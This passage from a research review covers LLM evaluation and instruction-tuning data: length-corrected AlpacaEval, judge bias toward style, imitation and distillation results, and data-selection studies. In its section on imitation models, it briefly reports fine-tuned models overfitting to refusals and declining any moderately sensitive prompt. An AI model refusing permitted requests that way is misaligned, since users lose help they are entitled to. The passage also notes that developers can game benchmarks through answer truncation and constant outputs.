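For example, suppose M = −0.2, φ = 0.8 and I = 0, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. The sum is 0.41, and logistic(0.41) is about 0.60, so if every prompt were like this one, the raw win rate would be 60%. At equal length the length term is zero and the sum is −0.2. Since logistic(−0.2) is about 0.45, the corrected win rate would be 45%, below the 50% needed to match the reference.

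Real corrections can also change the order of models:

| Model | Average length in characters | Raw win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the reference) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| A Mistral-based model from the company Snorkel | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% |

Dubois and colleagues also asked the same models to give concise or detailed answers. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed. After correction for length, the range narrowed to 41.9–51.6%. This is probably the clearest evidence of how much length alone can change an AlpacaEval score.

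The correction also brought the ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, an improvement just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The agreement is weaker among the best models. LMSYS (2024) measured a correlation of 0.908 on 20 top models, in a post introducing its own rival benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto.

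Correcting for response length can reverse the result of a small-data comparison. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) reports one such case, using Llama 3.1 8B and the WizardLM data. A subset chosen by IFD beat the full set on the raw win rate, 6.34% to 6.02%, but lost after the correction, 12.82% to 14.75%.

A developer could exploit the method by cutting short the answers a model was going to lose anyway, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to a set of GPT-4 answers, the score rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw score. The correction also leaves other biases in place, though the regression could include terms for lists or other features. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that even a program that gave the same irrelevant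 answer to every prompt could reach a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

### Style against substance

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, studied how judges weigh different qualities. They asked four judges for an overall preference on the 500 questions of Arena-Hard-Auto, and for separate preferences on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Averaged across the judges, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness.

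The correlation for style does not prove that style decided the result. The same judge gave all the scores together, so a good overall impression could have raised the style score. Correctness also had a high correlation. The group's second experiment is more informative because they changed the answers themselves. They took one model's answers and altered each in a single way, then measured how much its score fell:

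| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Blander, more repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible, with the facts kept | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone, with the facts kept | 96% |

A false statement lowered the model's score far less than a sarcastic tone did. The two changes are not equally large, since sarcasm affects the whole answer and the error affects only one fact. GPT-4o-mini did most of the rewriting and also judged the answers, so another judge might give different figures. Even so, a judge that lowers the score by only 13% when every answer contains a serious error is poorly suited to detecting gains in knowledge.

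Judges also miss errors in mathematics. When Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, with the answers in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. It could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was judging misled it. The failures fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved each problem first and then judged the answers with its own solution as a reference.

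Their results for models based on LLaMA 7B show what this means for small datasets:

| Fine-tuning data | Training tokens | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Alpaca | 4.4 million | 40.1 | 4.54 |
| 3,000 selected ShareGPT conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| All the ShareGPT conversations | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |

GPT-4 graded a model trained on 3,000 conversations as highly on MT-Bench as one trained on the full set, which had 365 million more tokens. But the model trained on the full set scored almost ten points higher on MMLU. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a small, high-quality set can quickly teach a style GPT-4 likes but cannot improve MMLU scores much. The MT-Bench grades alone would not have shown any benefit from the extra data.

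Feuer and colleagues found a similar split across many public datasets. They combined 19 benchmarks with known answers, covering world knowledge, instruction following and safety. Larger fine-tuning sets and more varied prompts predicted better results on these benchmarks, but not on Arena-Hard-Auto, which is scored by a judge. After further training on preference data, one model's Arena-Hard-Auto score rose from 18.0 to 40.8, while its world-knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8.

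### The case for preference scores

People use assistants to write letters, plans and explanations, which are better when they are clearly organised and pleasant in tone. Zheng and colleagues argue that human preference directly measures how useful a chatbot is in open-ended conversation. A model that could answer a question but replies with another question, as base models often do, is of little use to most users. Fine-tuning that corrects this is a real improvement, even if it does not raise the model's MMLU score.

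Like the judges, AlpacaFarm's human raters tended to prefer long answers and lists, which is why its designers originally left length uncorrected. They changed their view when developers began submitting models to the public leaderboard, where long answers could exploit the judge in ways that probably would not have worked on people. But correcting for length can remove some of the credit a longer answer deserves when it wins because it contains a step the user needed.

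Human raters in blind studies sometimes agree with the judge. Raters preferred AlpaGasus over Alpaca by 63 to 33, and preferred the model trained on the longest answers over Alpaca even when told to ignore length. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human experts about as often as they agreed with one another, but its agreement with them fell to about 70% when the two models were close in quality.

Agreement with human raters shows that the judge reflects people's preferences, but it doesn't show that those preferences track ability. AlpacaEval's developers warn that crowd workers often favour style over factual accuracy, so they might make the same mistakes as the judge. Zheng and colleagues recommend using preference scores together with ability benchmarks, which is better than relying on either alone.

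### Which tests researchers use now

*Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that judges' bias towards wordy answers varies between model families, so a correction tuned on one company's judge may not suit another's. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* reports that automatic rankings become much less accurate when the models perform similarly, as those compared in data-selection studies usually do.

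The choice of benchmark also affects how small a difference researchers can detect. In LMSYS's 2024 comparison, MT-Bench separated only 22.6% of model pairs with confidence, compared with 83.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 87.4% for Arena-Hard-Auto. A small lead on MT-Bench, which several small-data papers report, is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

Feuer and colleagues recommend IFEval for measuring instruction following in the narrow sense. Its prompts contain requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas, so a persuasive tone does not raise the score. The test does not measure whether the rest of the answer is true or useful.

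Researchers now combine the older tests. Han and Huang, for example, had GPT-4.1-mini compare answers in both orders on five prompt sets, including the four used for AlpaGasus. They also reported scores on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2.0 (both raw and length-controlled), and ability benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K. However, the evaluation toolkit EvalScope, according to its *alpaca eval* documentation page, offers the raw win rate against GPT-4 Turbo but not the length-controlled one.

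## Does training on a stronger model's answers transfer its abilities?

Training on a stronger model's answers transfers its style quickly but little of its general knowledge. Particular skills, such as solving mathematics problems, can transfer if the training examples demonstrate them and the base model is strong enough. In 2023, models trained to imitate ChatGPT impressed human raters but scored far below it on ability benchmarks. Later models trained on long worked solutions made much larger gains on tests with checkable answers.

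In 2023, many people expected imitation to erase the lead of closed models, which customers can use but not download. Alpaca had tied with its teacher in a small blind test, and LMSYS had announced that Vicuna reached over 90% of ChatGPT's quality. That May, Dylan Patel and Afzal Ahmad published a leaked Google memo titled "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI", where "moat" means a lasting advantage over competitors. Customers who buy access to a model can collect its answers, so if a few hundred dollars' worth were enough to copy the model, free versions would always catch up.

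### An attempt to copy ChatGPT

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this idea by building imitations of ChatGPT. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B on datasets of 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. The largest had more than 30 times as many tokens as the Alpaca data.

The group did not have to pay OpenAI for the broad data, because people had already posted many of ChatGPT's answers online. They collected about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a public dataset that compares ChatGPT with human writers, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat service Discord. The varied requests included programming, brainstorming and questions in many languages.

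About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. Three workers rated each pair, and the majority rating counted. The workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. As with LIMA, that figure counts ties in the smaller model's favour. The group had removed programming prompts because crowd workers could not review them reliably, so the ratings left out a skill in which ChatGPT was far ahead.

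The ratings stopped improving early as the amount of imitation data grew. More data did little to raise scores on MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions (factual questions that can be answered from Wikipedia), and sometimes lowered them. Scores rose steadily with the size of the base model.

To see what the extra data had taught, Gudibande and colleagues compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. A second ChatGPT answer to each prompt gave a rough upper limit:

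| Similarity to ChatGPT's answer | LLaMA before training | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

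By 150 million tokens, the imitation model was almost as similar to ChatGPT in these respects as ChatGPT was to itself. Most of the change had happened by 20 million tokens.

One of the paper's examples shows how this could mislead a rater. The question is how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older method of reinforcement learning. ChatGPT and the imitation model both open with an overview, list the differences and close with a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct, but the imitation model's answer includes the claim that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when the standard method has no critic. A crowd worker would need to know the subject or look it up to spot the error. GPT-4's judgments showed the same trends as the crowd workers', though it preferred ChatGPT slightly more often.

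### Why narrow imitation worked better

The group also tried to copy a single skill. They took ten question-answer pairs from the validation part of Natural Questions, and had a program show ChatGPT five of them at a time and ask for similar but distinct ones. This produced 6,000 training examples with answers of a few words each. The scores on Natural Questions were:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
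|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 targeted examples | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the targeted examples narrowed LLaMA 7B's gap to ChatGPT from 14 points to 9 and LLaMA 13B's from 11 to 4, while training on the much larger broad dataset widened both gaps.

Gudibande and colleagues attribute the difference to what the data covers. ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than LLaMA, and the imitation set was about a thousandth the size of LLaMA's pre-training data. A conversation about formatting a CV contains no facts about films or football, so training on it cannot supply them. They argue that an imitation model would need a vast and much more varied dataset, perhaps approaching the scale of pre-training, to match ChatGPT in all areas.

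This explains why broad imitation failed to help, but not why 6,000 short examples did, since they cannot have contained the answers to most of the test questions either. The examples more likely taught the model to treat each prompt as a quiz question and give its best short answer, using facts it had already learned. The test counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches a reference, so a model that has learned to write ChatGPT-style paragraphs might lose points even when it includes the right name.

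The group attributes the falling scores to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks, so the drop from 17 to 10 doesn't necessarily mean that LLaMA lost knowledge. ChatGPT's score of 31 may also be too low for the same reason, which would make the targeted models look closer to ChatGPT than they were. The paper describes the test prompt as including three solved examples in one place and none in another, and format would matter more without examples.

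Gudibande and colleagues acknowledge three other problems:

- ChatGPT's pre-training data is secret and may have included some of the test questions, which would exaggerate its lead.
- They used only supervised fine-tuning. An imitator could also use ChatGPT's judgments to train a model by reinforcement learning.
- They collected data in simple ways, and a method that chose its questions more carefully might have learned more from the same number of answers.

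They conclude that imitators could close the gap only with an "unwieldy" amount of data or with better base models, and they recommend improving the base models. They still see a use for imitation when a developer has a strong base model and wants to avoid paying people to write training answers.

### Different datasets teach different skills

In June 2023, Wang and colleagues published a broader comparison in *How Far Can Camels Go?*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on each of 12 datasets, and on mixtures of them, then tested several abilities. In these results, HumanEval is the percentage of problems the model solved in at least one of ten attempts:

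| Training data | Who wrote the answers | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | 28.6 | – |
| Worked solutions | People | 44.2 | 40.0 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 29.9 | 21.9 |
| Code-Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 42.5 | 13.5 | 34.2 | 15.8 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | GPT-4 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 |
| ShareGPT | Various chatbots | 49.3 | 27.0 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
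| Mixture of seven datasets | People and OpenAI models | 49.3 | 40.5 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

Models improved most at the skills their training examples demonstrated. Worked solutions raised the mathematics score from 14.5 to 40.0, and 20,000 programming examples raised the HumanEval score by 5.6 points. Neither dataset improved the other skill much. People wrote the worked solutions, so the largest gain in mathematics from a single dataset did not require a stronger model's answers.

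The two Alpaca rows come closer to isolating the effect of the teacher, because they use the same instructions. The model trained on GPT-4's answers scored 7 points higher on GSM8K and 6.7 points higher on HumanEval than the one trained on text-davinci-003's. But GPT-4's answers were also two and a half times as long on average, so they may have taught the model to write out more steps.

The ShareGPT result conflicts with the finding that broad imitation improves nothing. Part of the disagreement may come from how the groups ran MMLU. Gudibande and colleagues put five solved examples in the prompt, which help a base model answer in the right format and leave less for fine-tuning to add, while Wang and colleagues gave none. But Wang and colleagues included eight worked examples in their GSM8K prompts, and the ShareGPT model still scored almost twice as high as plain LLaMA. They agree that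 imitation had failed to bring open models close to the best closed ones, but argue that it can improve models significantly if the data covers a wide range of skills.

A large gap remained in any case. Training LLaMA 65B on the seven-dataset mixture raised its MMLU score by only half a point, from 58.7 to 59.2, when ChatGPT scored 67.9. On HumanEval it went from 46.9 to 49.4, and ChatGPT scored 88.4. The base model mattered more. When the group used the same mixture on four base models of about 7 billion parameters, the average score rose with the amount of pre-training:

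| Base model | Pre-training tokens | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 180 billion | 22.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 26.2 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1.0 trillion | 38.3 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 2.0 trillion | 45.7 |

These models also differ in other ways, such as the quality of their pre-training text, so the table does not measure the effect of pre-training length alone. It does show how much the results of fine-tuning on the same data can depend on a model's pre-training.

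Style also hid a difference in ability in the study's human evaluation. Eighteen researchers and students tended to prefer the answers of a 7B model trained on the mixture that included OpenAI outputs to those of a 65B model trained only on human-written data. But when they judged each answer separately, they found the larger model's answers acceptable more often.

Imitation models can exaggerate their teacher's behavior. In a test that prompts models to produce hate speech, LLaMA 13B produced toxic text 82.6% of the time before fine-tuning and 2.5% after training on ShareGPT, compared with 27.7% for ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues suspect that their models had overfitted to refusals in the training data and refused any prompt that was even moderately sensitive.

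### Reasoning traces

The best evidence that imitation can transfer a real skill comes from reasoning traces. These are the steps a model writes out before its final answer, often including checks, corrections and abandoned attempts. The ChatGPT conversations of 2023 mostly contained just the finished answer, perhaps with a short explanation.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek first created such a teacher with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek rewarded a large base model for correct final answers to mathematics, programming and logic problems, without prescribing how to reach them. During training, the model began to write longer solutions and check its own work. Its score on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning traces were hard to read and mixed languages (*Test-Time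 Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026), so DeepSeek added supervised fine-tuning and further reinforcement learning to produce the final model, R1.

The company then used R1 to generate 800,000 training samples and fine-tuned smaller open models on them. These models are known as the R1-distilled models, and they had no reinforcement learning of their own. DeepSeek compared them with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not write long traces. The other tests here are MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, GPQA Diamond, which has 198 PhD-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test:

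| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
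| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Style cannot explain these scores, because the tests have right answers. The 32B model came within about 7 points of its teacher on AIME. Its base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, scored 16.8 in a separate study. If the two measurements are comparable, training on the teacher's answers closed almost nine-tenths of the gap between the base model and the teacher.

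In the smallest model, the transfer was weaker for science and coding. With 1.5 billion parameters, it scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but 16 points lower on both GPQA and LiveCodeBench. GPQA requires knowledge of biology, chemistry and physics as well as reasoning, and a model this small probably has much less of that knowledge than GPT-4o. The result fits the 2023 finding that a way of answering transfers more easily than a large number of facts.

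DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could acquire the skill without a teacher. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the 32B base model scored 47.0 on AIME, compared with 72.6 for the distilled version. According to *Scale or Reason?* (2025), several developers now report that distillation is the standard way to train the smaller models in a family. Its advantage over reinforcement learning averaged 13 points across DeepSeek's four tests, but Mistral found a difference of less than 2 points with a 24-billion-parameter model.

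### From 800,000 traces to 1,000

Within weeks of R1's release, other groups reported large gains from around 1,000 traces. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to write a trace and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could already solve. They then selected 1,000 of the remaining 24,496 questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with longer traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a Qwen model that had already been instruction-tuned, took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors.

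The resulting model, s1-32B, also uses budget forcing, in which a program blocks the marker that would end the model's reasoning and adds the word "Wait" so that the model continues. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", but after "Wait" it reread the question and found three.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) were even more selective in *LIMO*. They reduced tens of millions of candidate problems to 817 that strong reasoning models often got wrong. After studying solutions from people and several models, including R1, they favoured those that spent more words on the difficult steps and often checked intermediate results. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports a similar experiment with 920 examples from R1.

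All of these experiments used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

| Training set | Examples | Source of the traces | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 | Gemini | 26.7 | 50.0, or 56.7 with budget forcing |
| LIMO | 817 | People and several models | 16.5 | 57.1 |
| *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* | 920 | R1 | 16.8 | 61.2 |
| OpenThoughts, tested by Ye and colleagues | 114,000 | R1 | 16.5 | 50.2 |
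| DeepSeek's distilled model | 800,000 | R1 | – | 72.6 |

Small differences in this table mean little. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points, and budget forcing raised the score of s1-32B by two problems. The s1 and LIMO groups report scores 10 points apart for the same model before training, perhaps because one took a single answer to each problem and the other averaged 16. But three groups found gains of 23 to 44 points, which are too large and too consistent to be measurement error.

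The training sets included older AIME problems, so these gains are partly narrow imitation. But memorised questions probably don't explain the whole gain. The model trained on 920 examples also improved from 8.3 to 50.0 on AIME 2025, which took place after Alibaba released the base model. LIMO's model improved from 48.2 to 73.4 on Chinese graduate-school entrance problems, although its training set contained no problems in Chinese.

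These models seem to have learned a way of working through problems. Muennighoff and colleagues found that only 53.6% of the answers in their 1,000 examples were correct, and they kept the wrong ones because they wanted to capture the reasoning process. Examples with so many errors would be a poor source of facts, but a trace that ends in the wrong answer can still show how to break a problem into parts and recheck a doubtful step.

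Training on reasoning traces may have transferred abilities that training on ChatGPT's conversations did not because a habit of checking each step is useful in almost any calculation, while the answer to a question about a film helps with few other questions. The trace data is also narrower than the 2023 conversations. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the distilled models, reports that their datasets typically consist of mathematics or programming problems with validated R1 solutions.

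It is less clear whether 1,000 traces are as good as many more. Muennighoff and colleagues' model scored 53.3 when trained on all 59,000 of their examples and 50.0 when trained on the selected 1,000 under the same conditions. The difference amounts to one test problem, and its 95% interval runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better for the full set. DeepSeek's 800,000 samples produced a higher score than any of the small sets, but R1 is also a better teacher than the Gemini model, which itself scored 60.0. A later version of s1 that used R1's traces did better than the original.

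Ye and colleagues go further and argue that selection matters more than quantity, because a model trained on LIMO's 817 examples outscored one trained on the 114,000 in OpenThoughts. OpenThoughts is a public collection of R1's solutions to problems in mathematics, science and programming. In their tests, the OpenThoughts model scored 80.6 on MATH-500, barely higher than the 79.4 it scored before the training. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored 94.3 after training on seven times as many R1 samples. So training on a large set of R1's answers can work very well, and the weak OpenThoughts result may be due to its mix of problems or to how Ye and colleagues trained on it.

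### How much depends on the base model

Ye and colleagues ran a direct test of the base model's role. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models with the same architecture on the same 817 examples. The newer one had better pre-training data, especially in mathematics and programming:

| Model before LIMO training | AIME 2024 after | MATH-500 after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | 10.0 | 60.4 |
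| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 57.1 | 94.8 |

The newer model gained about 40 points on AIME, while the older one finished at 10.0 and so gained at most 10. The two may also have differed in their earlier instruction training, but the difference in gains is strong evidence that the 817 examples alone did not produce the skill.

Size matters too. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports what happened when researchers trained smaller Qwen2.5 models on the 1,000 examples from s1, and compares them with the R1-distilled models:

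| Model size | MATH, 1,000 examples | MATH, 800,000 samples | AIME, 1,000 examples | AIME, 800,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 42.6 | 81.8 | 6.7 | 40.0 |
| 7B | 74.0 | 88.2 | 10.0 | 36.7 |
| 14B | 79.4 | 90.4 | 23.3 | 58.6 |
| 32B | 87.0 | 91.4 | 36.7 | 83.3 |

On the easier MATH problems, the larger dataset's advantage shrank from 39 points at 1.5B to 4 points at 32B. On GPQA, both 32B models scored about 60. On AIME, the larger dataset stayed well ahead at every size. The AIME scores are noisy (the distilled 7B model scored below the 1.5B model), and the two groups of models also had different teachers. Even so, the small models trained on 1,000 examples did not match those trained on 800,000.

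The later work therefore supports part of the 2023 conclusion and overturns part of it. Gudibande and colleagues were right that the base model limits what imitation can achieve. They also said that closing the gap would take better base models and far more imitation data, and the later work had both. By 2025, developers had added enormous amounts of mathematics to pre-training. Ye and colleagues estimate that Llama 3's training data included 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematics, more than all of Llama 2's training data. Even if DeepSeek's 800,000 samples averaged only 1,000 tokens each, they would contain more than five times as many tokens as the largest imitation set in the 2023 study.

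But the title *The False Promise* is too strong for mathematics and programming. Ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's reasoning traces can bring a good base model most of the way to the teacher's performance on hard problems, and 1,000 examples can produce much of that gain. No one has shown anything similar for factual knowledge across all subjects.

Some researchers explain the small-data results with a version of the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the 1,000-example result as showing that reasoning ability is "latent in pretrained weights". The contrast between the two 32B Qwen models fits this view. So does the study of 920 examples, in which the base model solved 16.8% of AIME 2024 problems on an average attempt but 46.9% at least once in eight attempts. The 1.5B models are harder to explain this way, since they needed many more than 1,000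 examples to do well.

### The dispute over Chinese models

How much developers gain from distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, has become a diplomatic issue. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The advisory says distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and that they used proxy services to get around regional restrictions. Distillation is not illegal in itself, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents. However, OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission. In talks in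 July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

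The public evidence does not settle how much of the Chinese models' progress comes from distillation. The US intelligence advisory lists the American models that each company allegedly used, but does not estimate how much weaker the Chinese models would have been without them. Some of the models it lists for DeepSeek, such as GPT-5, came out months after R1, so they could only have helped with later versions. The advisory also says that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out distilled data. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, calls this challenge the advisory's sharpest line. In DeepSeek's favour, *DeepSeek-R1* reports an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that was released before OpenAI's first reasoning model and so could not have learned from such a model's traces. Reinforcement learning alone brought it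 to 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. This is evidence that the method works without a reasoning teacher, but 22.3% is far below R1's 79.8%, and the experiment cannot show what R1 itself was trained on.

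## Do selected subsets beat random ones of the same size?

Selected subsets sometimes beat random ones of the same size. The best methods that pick examples similar to a known target task do so, and their lead can grow when the pool is large and unbalanced. Methods that score examples for general quality or difficulty have a weaker record. Some of them win on small pools from a single source, such as the Alpaca data, but on much larger pools they often do worse than a random draw, which requires no scoring.

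### Why a random subset is the right comparison

A selected subset may do as well as the full pool because the pool is redundant. If a pool contains ten near-copies of each useful example, almost any tenth of it would produce much the same model. A smaller set can also reduce overfitting, whichever examples remain. Both effects apply to a random subset of the same size, so if the selected subset reliably beats it, the choice of examples has to be the reason.

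Results from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, show how much this matters. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 70,000 WizardLM examples and on several subsets of 10,000, then averaged its scores on six benchmarks for reasoning, knowledge and programming:

| Training set | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 70,000 examples | 63.30 |
| 10,000 chosen by SelectIT | 63.71 |
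| 10,000 chosen by IFD | 64.13 |
| 10,000 chosen by ZIP | 64.53 |
| 10,000 chosen at random | 64.74 |

SelectIT has the model rate each example and favours ratings the model gives with confidence. ZIP selects a subset that a compression program cannot shrink much, a sign that it contains little repetition. Both methods and IFD beat the full pool, so any of them could have looked successful without the random subset for comparison, but all three lost to that subset.

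A random subset also has roughly the same mix of topics as the pool. If one kind of example makes up a share p of the pool, a random subset of n examples contains np of them on average, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). For a kind with a 2% share and a subset of 10,000, the average is 200 examples and the standard deviation is 14. Small subsets are more likely to miss rare kinds entirely. A kind that makes up one in 2,000 examples has about a 61% chance of being missing from a random subset of 1,000.

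### Six methods on pools of up to a million examples

Most selection methods beat a random baseline in the papers that introduced them, usually on pools of 50,000 to 300,000 examples. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested six methods on two larger pools: OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million examples from 16 sources, and the English part of WildChat, which has about 440,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT.

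Besides IFD, LESS, SelectIT and ZIP, they tried cross-entropy, which keeps the examples with the highest loss, and DiverseEvol, which repeatedly adds the examples least like those it already has. Each method chose 10,000 examples. The group also drew five random subsets of that size, so they could see how much the scores vary by luck. Each score below averages results on MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, BBH and two versions of IFEval:

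| Pool and base model | Full pool | Random, mean (range) | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Qwen2 7B | 59.7 | 58.1 (57.0–59.3) | DiverseEvol, 59.6 | Cross-entropy, 54.0 |
| OpenHermes, Llama 3 8B | 57.2 | 53.0 (51.6–54.0) | DiverseEvol, 53.5 | Cross-entropy, 47.6 |
| WildChat, Qwen2 7B | 61.7 | 59.2 (58.5–59.6) | ZIP, 60.5 | LESS, 53.8 |
| WildChat, Llama 3 8B | 54.6 | 53.4 (52.8–54.4) | ZIP, 54.6 | SelectIT, 51.2 |

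No method consistently beat random selection by more than one point. Of the 24 combinations of method, pool and model, nine beat the random mean, four of them by more than a point. IFD and SelectIT scored below the random mean in all four combinations of pool and model. Training on the full pool beat the random mean every time, so the additional examples were not all redundant. The gap was largest in mathematics, where Llama 3 scored 73.2 on GSM8K after training on all of OpenHermes and between 53.9 and 59.7 after training on the random subsets.

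Xia and colleagues also report a significance test, in which no method was significantly better than random selection (the lowest p-value was 0.30). But this test could hardly have found a difference. The reported p-values match a calculation that pools seven numbers for each method (its six scores and their average) and compares them with the 35 corresponding numbers from the random subsets. Scores are around 80 on GSM8K and around 37 on IFEval, so the differences between benchmarks are much larger than any difference between methods. Even a method that gained 5 points on every benchmark would get a p-value of about 0.11.

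Comparing only the averages gives a more sensitive test. The averages of the five random subsets had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.9 points, depending on the setting, so a single run would need a lead of about 1.1 to 2.2 points to be significant at the 5% level. Two of the 24 results reach that threshold, ZIP and cross-entropy with Qwen2 on WildChat, and chance alone would produce about one. The scores support the claim that no method wins consistently, but they do not rule out small gains from the better methods. For example, DiverseEvol beat all five random subsets of OpenHermes with Qwen2, and did so again in a repeat of the experiment with 50,000 examples.

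The study was not a fair test of LESS, which needs examples of a target task. The researchers wanted a general assistant, so they gave LESS 1,000 random examples from the pool as the target. They also had to simplify DiverseEvol, because the original would have needed more than a terabyte of memory.

Two further experiments suggest why the scoring methods did badly. In the first, the group sorted OpenHermes into clusters of similar examples and took the highest-scoring ones from each cluster. This raised the average in six of eight cases, by as much as 4.9 points for cross-entropy with Llama 3, so spreading the selection across the pool recovered some of the performance lost by selecting on scores. All eight results were still below the random mean, so using the scores gave no advantage over choosing at random.

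In the second, they chose long examples from each cluster. With Llama 3, this rule beat the random subsets' mean score by 3.2 points on OpenHermes and 2.2 on WildChat, but with Qwen2 it made little difference. All the benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so a judge's preference for long answers cannot explain the gain. The group suggests that weaker base models benefit most from long training texts.

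### Choosing for a known task from 5.8 million examples

*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a larger pool of 5.8 million examples, and most of its selection methods were also given a few examples of the target task. The pool contains all the data that the developers of Tülu 2, an open instruction-tuned model, considered before narrowing it down to a training set. It is very unbalanced, with about 94% coming from FLAN and a related collection called Open Orca.

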